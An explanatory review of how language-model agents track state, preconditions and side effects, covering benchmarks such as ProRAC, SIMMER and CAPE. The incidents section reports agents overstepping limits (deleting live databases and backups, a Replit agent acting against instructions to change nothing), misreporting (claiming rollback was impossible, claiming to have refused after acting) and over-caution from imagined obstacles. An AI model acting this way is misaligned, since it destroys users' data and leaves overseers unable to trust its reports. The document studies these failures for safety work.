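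Complete problem files seem much harder to translate correctly than goals alone. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether a translated problem has the same meaning as the original. More than 96% of the translations had valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% were correct. Older models may explain part of the difference from the goal-only test. Length is another likely reason, because one wrong fact can make a file incorrect. The problems that Rosa and colleagues used from Planetarium and similar domains averaged about 13 starting facts and five goal facts.

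Both tests supply the domain, so the model doesn't have to write any preconditions or effects. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a harder benchmark that withholds them. The model gets a general description of the task, the action names, the objects, the starting state and the goal, and has to work out the rest. This is closer to the qualification problem, although the model can get credit only for preconditions that the benchmark's authors included.

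A domain's rules are also harder to grade than a goal, because two authors can describe the same actions with different fluents. *SPAR* (2025), a study of domains for flying robots, compares what the rules allow by running plans made with the generated domain in the reference domain, and vice versa. The two directions catch different mistakes. If the generated domain lacks a precondition, some of its plans will fail in the reference domain. If it has an invented precondition, some of the reference plans will fail in the generated domain.

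### ProRAC and updates in English

*ProRAC* uses no formal language or solver. A language model first extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question. It then handles one action per call, using the current state and an English description of the domain's preconditions and effects. In each call, it checks whether the action is possible and writes out the new state of every object. A final call compares the last state with the question. A question with 19 actions therefore takes at least 21 calls.

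The method is similar to written reasoning, except that the prompt contains only what the model needs for the next step. The model can't confuse the current action with earlier ones, because they have been removed. The table gives average scores over seven domains of ActionReasoningBench, with corrected labels. The first number in each cell is for ordinary prompting and the second for ProRAC.

| Model | Executability | Effects | Fluent tracking | State tracking |
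|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% → 93% | 78% → 95% | 84% → 95% | 76% → 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% → 95% | 79% → 97% | 85% → 95% | 75% → 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% → 84% | 71% → 67% | 79% → 79% | 68% → 69% |

The two larger models improved in every category. Showing GPT-4o two worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in a single prompt helped much less, raising its averages to 86%, 81%, 85% and 80%. Some of ProRAC's advantage may come from its domain descriptions, and testing it without them would show how much.

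GPT-4o-mini improved substantially only on executability. In Depots, its score for effects fell from 58% to 44%, probably because its mistakes carried over from one call to the next.

State tracking in Visitall got worse for all three models. GPT-4o dropped from 80% to 53%, probably from 12 correct answers out of 15 to eight. *ProRAC* attributes this to the long list of connections between squares in the starting state. These connections never change, but the model has to rewrite them at every step and may lose one each time. A program would avoid this problem, as would a version of ProRAC that stored the connections separately and asked the model to rewrite only the facts that can change. The method did help with executability in Visitall, where GPT-4o rose from 69% to 95%.

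The results for plan validation were also mixed. On true/false questions from six ACPBench domains, ProRAC lowered DeepSeek-V3's average from 92% to 77%. The models sometimes rejected plans that worked. Checking every action separately could make this more likely, since one wrongly rejected action is enough to reject the whole plan.

No one seems to have published a comparison of ProRAC and a solver-based pipeline on the same questions, but their weaknesses differ. A solver applies correct rules without error, though one bad rule can make the whole pipeline fail. ProRAC doesn't need an exact translation, but it can make a mistake in any update.

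ProRAC also requires someone to write a description of each domain by hand, along with worked examples for the prompts. English is easier to write than PDDL, but the writer still has to think of every precondition.

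## What these errors do in planning agents

An agent carries out the actions it chooses, so a wrong prediction can lead it to delete a file or spoil a meal, whereas a language model that only answers questions about a plan would just lose a mark. The harm depends partly on whether the agent or its user notices the mistake in time.

### When an error message appears

Suppose an agent has to copy last year's reports to an archive and delete the originals.

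| Error | What the agent does | Error message |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated belief | deletes a report it copied an hour ago, although a colleague has edited it since | none, because deleting the file is still possible |
| Missed precondition | copies the reports to a full disk | yes, because the system checks for free space |
| Unforeseen side effect | deletes files that a web page links to | none at the time |
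| Imagined obstacle | leaves a report where it is because it assumes the file is locked | none, because the agent never tries |

An error message appears only if a system checks a condition when the agent acts and the condition fails. Acting on an outdated belief sometimes triggers an error message by luck, for example if the colleague has renamed the report. An imagined obstacle never triggers an error message, so an agent as over-cautious as the models tested on CORE-100 would get no warning.

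An agent's account of what it did can also be wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

Outdated beliefs are common in agents that remember their users over long periods. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents notice that a stored fact no longer holds and act accordingly. The best model scored 55.2%. Models often accepted an outdated assumption in a user's question. They also struggled to recognise when one change made related memories invalid, which is the ramification problem applied to an agent's memory. For instance, if a user moves to another city, the agent should also stop relying on its stored information about their commute.

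### Lost files and databases

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported losing files to Gemini CLI, a Google coding assistant that runs commands on the user's computer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, a command to create a folder failed, but the assistant continued as if the command had worked. Its next commands were supposed to move the files into that folder, but they overwrote all but one of them. This could happen if the system gave each file the missing folder's name, so that each file replaced the one before.

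An unforeseen effect seems to have caused more damage at PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential mismatch in the company's test environment. The AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026) says the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which destroyed the live database and its backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the backups were on the same volume and that the hosting company's interface required no confirmation. The evidence that the agent didn't foresee the result is weak, because it is mainly the model's own later explanation of its behaviour. In the founder's screenshots, quoted in globalcommunityweekly's *AI Agent Deletes Startup’s Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*, the agent said it had guessed.

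A better-known incident is a weaker example of these errors. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page doesn't attribute the deletion to a mistake about the state, and disobeying an instruction is a different kind of failure. But the page reports that the agent wrongly claimed a rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery. The user recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025).

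### An unwashed cutting board

Incidents like these don't show how often agents make such errors. *SIMMER* measures these errors in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, based on recipes from wikiHow and Instructables. A model receives the objects, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and one of 100 cooking tasks. It then writes a complete plan, and a program called an executor runs it step by step.

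The executor records an *immediate failure* when a precondition doesn't hold, for example when the agent tries to pick up an egg while holding a bowl. It also tracks contamination and which appliances are on. At the end, it checks for *latent failures*, errors that didn't stop any step but made the outcome bad, such as serving contaminated food or leaving the stove on.

Suppose the agent is making chicken with a salad.

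| Step | Can the agent do it? | Cutting board afterwards | Vegetables afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice the raw chicken on the board | yes | contaminated | clean |
| Cook the chicken | yes | contaminated | clean |
| Slice the vegetables on the same board | yes | contaminated | contaminated |
| Serve the salad | yes | contaminated | contaminated |

Washing the board before slicing the vegetables would have prevented the failure. *SIMMER* calls such a failure *irreversible* because no later action can make the salad safe. A stove left on is also a latent failure, but the agent can still switch it off.

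All three classical problems contribute to the contaminated salad. Slicing raw chicken has the indirect effect of contaminating the board, the board stays contaminated while the agent does other things, and a clean board is an unstated precondition for making a safe salad.

### Plans that ran without an error message

| Model | Plans without errors | Immediate failures | Latent failures | Irreversible failures |
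|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 66% | 32% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 74% | 56% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 85% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 96% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 99% | 46% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99% | 52% | 45% |

Each of the last three columns gives the share of plans with at least one failure of that kind. The most common cause of latent failures was overlooking how a state such as contamination spreads from one object to another. Plans also left out unstated precautions and the step of switching appliances off once the dish was ready.

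Only 81 of the 600 plans had no immediate failure, and almost half of these (38) still ended badly because of a latent one. The other 225 plans with latent failures also had immediate ones, but the executor keeps going after a failed step. In a real kitchen, many of those plans would have stopped before anyone served the food. The range of 29% to 56% therefore describes the plans the models wrote and doesn't estimate how often a robot following them would spoil a meal.

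GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort, Llama and Qwen had reasoning switched off, and the study lists no reasoning setting for the other three models. The scores probably understate what the same models could do with more reasoning. None of the models received feedback during execution, so they also had little chance to learn from mistakes.

### Self-critique and foresight

*SIMMER* tested two prompting remedies. With *self-critique*, the model reviewed its finished plan against a checklist and wrote a corrected version. With *foresight*, the model had to check the current state, the preconditions, the effects and possible hazards before choosing each step. The table shows the average number of failures per plan.

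| Model | All failures: original | Self-critique | Foresight | Latent failures: original | Self-critique | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.86 | 1.62 | 0.81 | 1.11 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.47 | 3.01 | 1.45 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.54 | 7.10 | 2.89 | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.53 | 6.76 | 5.30 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.92 |
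| Qwen 3.5 27B | 6.15 | 5.72 | 5.44 | 1.73 | 1.35 | 1.32 |

Self-critique raised the total number of errors for Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. But Gemini also produced more error-free plans than before (27% instead of 17%), so it must have repaired some plans and made others much worse. *SIMMER* suggests that the weaker models couldn't reason well enough to review a plan. The prompt may also have contributed, because it required them to return the corrected plan without any reasoning, which left a model with reasoning switched off nowhere to work through the checklist.

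The foresight prompt lowered the average for every model, and the share of error-free plans rose to 54% for GPT-5.4 and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.4 also went from low to high reasoning effort in these runs, and Opus 4.6 had extended thinking switched on, so their gains combine the effects of the prompt and the extra reasoning. DeepSeek's settings stayed the same and its failures still fell by more than half, so the prompt probably helps by itself.

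The foresight prompt also listed hazards that the executor checks for, such as using one cutting board for raw protein and vegetables. In a further test on GPT-5.4, tracking the state without these safety checks cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at 1.13. The safety checks without state tracking cut latent failures to 0.55 and barely affected immediate ones. It's unclear how well the prompt would work for hazards it doesn't mention.

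### Recovering from failed steps

*SIMMER* also tested GPT-5.4 with ReAct, a method in which the model chooses one action at a time and sees the updated state after each. With this feedback, immediate failures almost disappeared, falling from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The share of plans without errors fell from 13% to 10%. *SIMMER* attributes the rise in latent failures to the actions the model added when it replanned, each of which could create a new hazard without triggering a message.

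*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method for robots, had a similar limitation. When a step failed, the system prompted the language model for a corrective action, and the prompt could include the unmet precondition. For example, a one-armed robot holding an object had to put it down before picking up another. The researchers tested the method on 100 tasks in seven simulated homes, and people judged whether a sample of the plans would accomplish the task.

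| Method | Plans in which every step was executable | Plans judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 73% | 38% |
| SayCan, which chooses only among executable actions | 100% | 29% |
| CAPE, reporting only that the step failed | 98% | 41% |
| CAPE, naming the failed precondition | 98% | 43% |
| The same with three examples and a new way of selecting actions | 96% | 50% |

Feedback made nearly every plan executable, but half or more were still wrong. Naming the failed precondition helped little in the simulation. It seemed to help more on a real robot, where the share of correct plans rose from 18% to 32%, although that test covered only six tasks in two rooms. Someone also has to define CAPE's preconditions in advance, so it can't identify an obstacle that nobody thought of.

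### Side effects and the frame problem

An agent can also cause harm that it predicts correctly, if its goal doesn't penalize that harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else the robot should leave alone.

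"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes in a footnote that avoiding side effects seems intuitively related to the frame problem. Both require a general default to replace a long list of unchanged facts. But solving the frame problem would only tell a robot which facts will stay the same, not which ones should. A robot with a perfect solution would know that it was about to break a vase and might still knock it over.

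Amodei and colleagues considered several defaults for judging how much a robot has changed its surroundings. If the robot loses reward for any difference from the starting state, it will also try to stop people from changing things. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan counts as constant if the description includes only that the fan is on, but as always changing if the description includes the position of the blades. Fodor's fridgeons raised the same difficulty for inertia.

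*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the idea into a small test based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player can push boxes but not pull them. An agent that pushes a box into a corner can never get it out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) emphasises that side effects also arise because an agent's model of its environment always leaves something out. A penalty for breaking vases doesn't help if the robot fails to predict that the vase will break.

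*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether language models make unwanted changes in 201 office tasks. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and almost any other change counts as damage. For example, an agent asked to move a meeting shouldn't also send new invitations to outside partners. This resembles PDDL's rule that facts not listed in an action's effects stay the same, except that here they *ought* to stay the same.

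Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that met the goal, the rate was 12.8%. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and the goal automatically counted as met. Without those requests, the rate was 4.1%.

The rate was also about twice as high when the item was linked to others, such as one meeting in a series, as when it stood alone or involved outside recipients. Ambiguous requests seem to explain this too. Without them, the rate is roughly 7% to 9% for every type of task, so the results don't show that links between items themselves cause more damage. They also don't show that the models failed to foresee the changes. An agent that comments on a related ticket is mistaken about what the user wanted, but it presumably knows that the ticket will have a new comment.

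### Checking, simulating and undoing

An agent can guard against these errors by querying the state before acting, simulating an action's effects, or using operations it can undo.

| Error | Querying the state | Simulating the effects | Reversible operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated belief | corrects it, unless the state changes again before the action | no help if the simulation starts from the same belief | allow repair once someone notices |
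| Missed precondition | helps if the agent knows what to check | helps if the simulator includes the condition | limit the damage from a partly completed action |
| Unforeseen side effect | rarely helps | helps if the simulator includes the rule behind the effect | allow repair, unless the effect has spread too far |
| Imagined obstacle | can show that the obstacle doesn't exist | can show that the action should work | make it safer to try |

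Querying usually takes the least effort. One command to list the folders would have shown Gemini CLI that the new folder was missing. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) require such checks in the test environment for *Small agents should know what their tools do*. Each tool is labeled with its type of effect, and an agent must read the relevant data before changing it and get the user's confirmation before doing anything it can't undo.

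There is also evidence that agents handle uncertain outcomes badly. In another study, frontier agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of the episodes in which the first attempt's result was still unknown or the request had arrived twice. Repeating an action can send a second payment. Checking whether the action has already happened could prevent some of these mistakes, as could an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a duplicate.

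A query helps only if the agent asks the right question and uses the answer. The PocketOS agent would have needed to check where the backups were. In the file-lock experiment, a small model targeted locked files even when its prompt included an accurate table of the locks.

Simulation can reveal consequences that no query about the present would show. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between using simulation to choose among possible actions and using it to screen an agent's proposed action. In an example from *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), an agent trapped in a room can break down a metal door or crawl through an air vent. It simulates both before committing to the vent. However, agents in the study made poor use of simulation. Like solvers, simulations depend on the rules they contain, so a kitchen simulator without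 a rule for contamination would show no problem with the salad.

Reversible operations don't require anyone to predict the error, but few actions are completely reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. PocketOS lost its recent backups along with the data, so it couldn't meet the first condition. An email to a customer fails the last one, even if the agent deletes its own copy.

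Undoing an action can also have side effects. In their experiments, Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after someone else had added to it. The original text came back, but the other person's work disappeared. Merging the versions kept both when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when the changes overlapped.

Keeping the agent away from anything it could irreversibly damage is often safest. After the deletion in July 2025, Replit separated its development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent only plans. An agent can also ask for permission before risky actions, but this interrupts the user. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, the rules would have required about 1.6 approvals per run.

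Benchmarks give developers little reason to build in a way to reverse an agent's actions. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, the benchmarks it reviewed don't score whether an agent recorded how to reverse an action. An irreversible payment counts as correct if it completes the task, even if the information it was based on later proves out of date.

A rollback also has to include what the agent remembers. *Planarian* (2026), which presents a system for saving and restoring an agent's state, requires local files, remote services and the agent's context to stay consistent. Otherwise, the files may return to their earlier state while the context still lists the change as done, and the agent will plan its next step as if the change were still in place.
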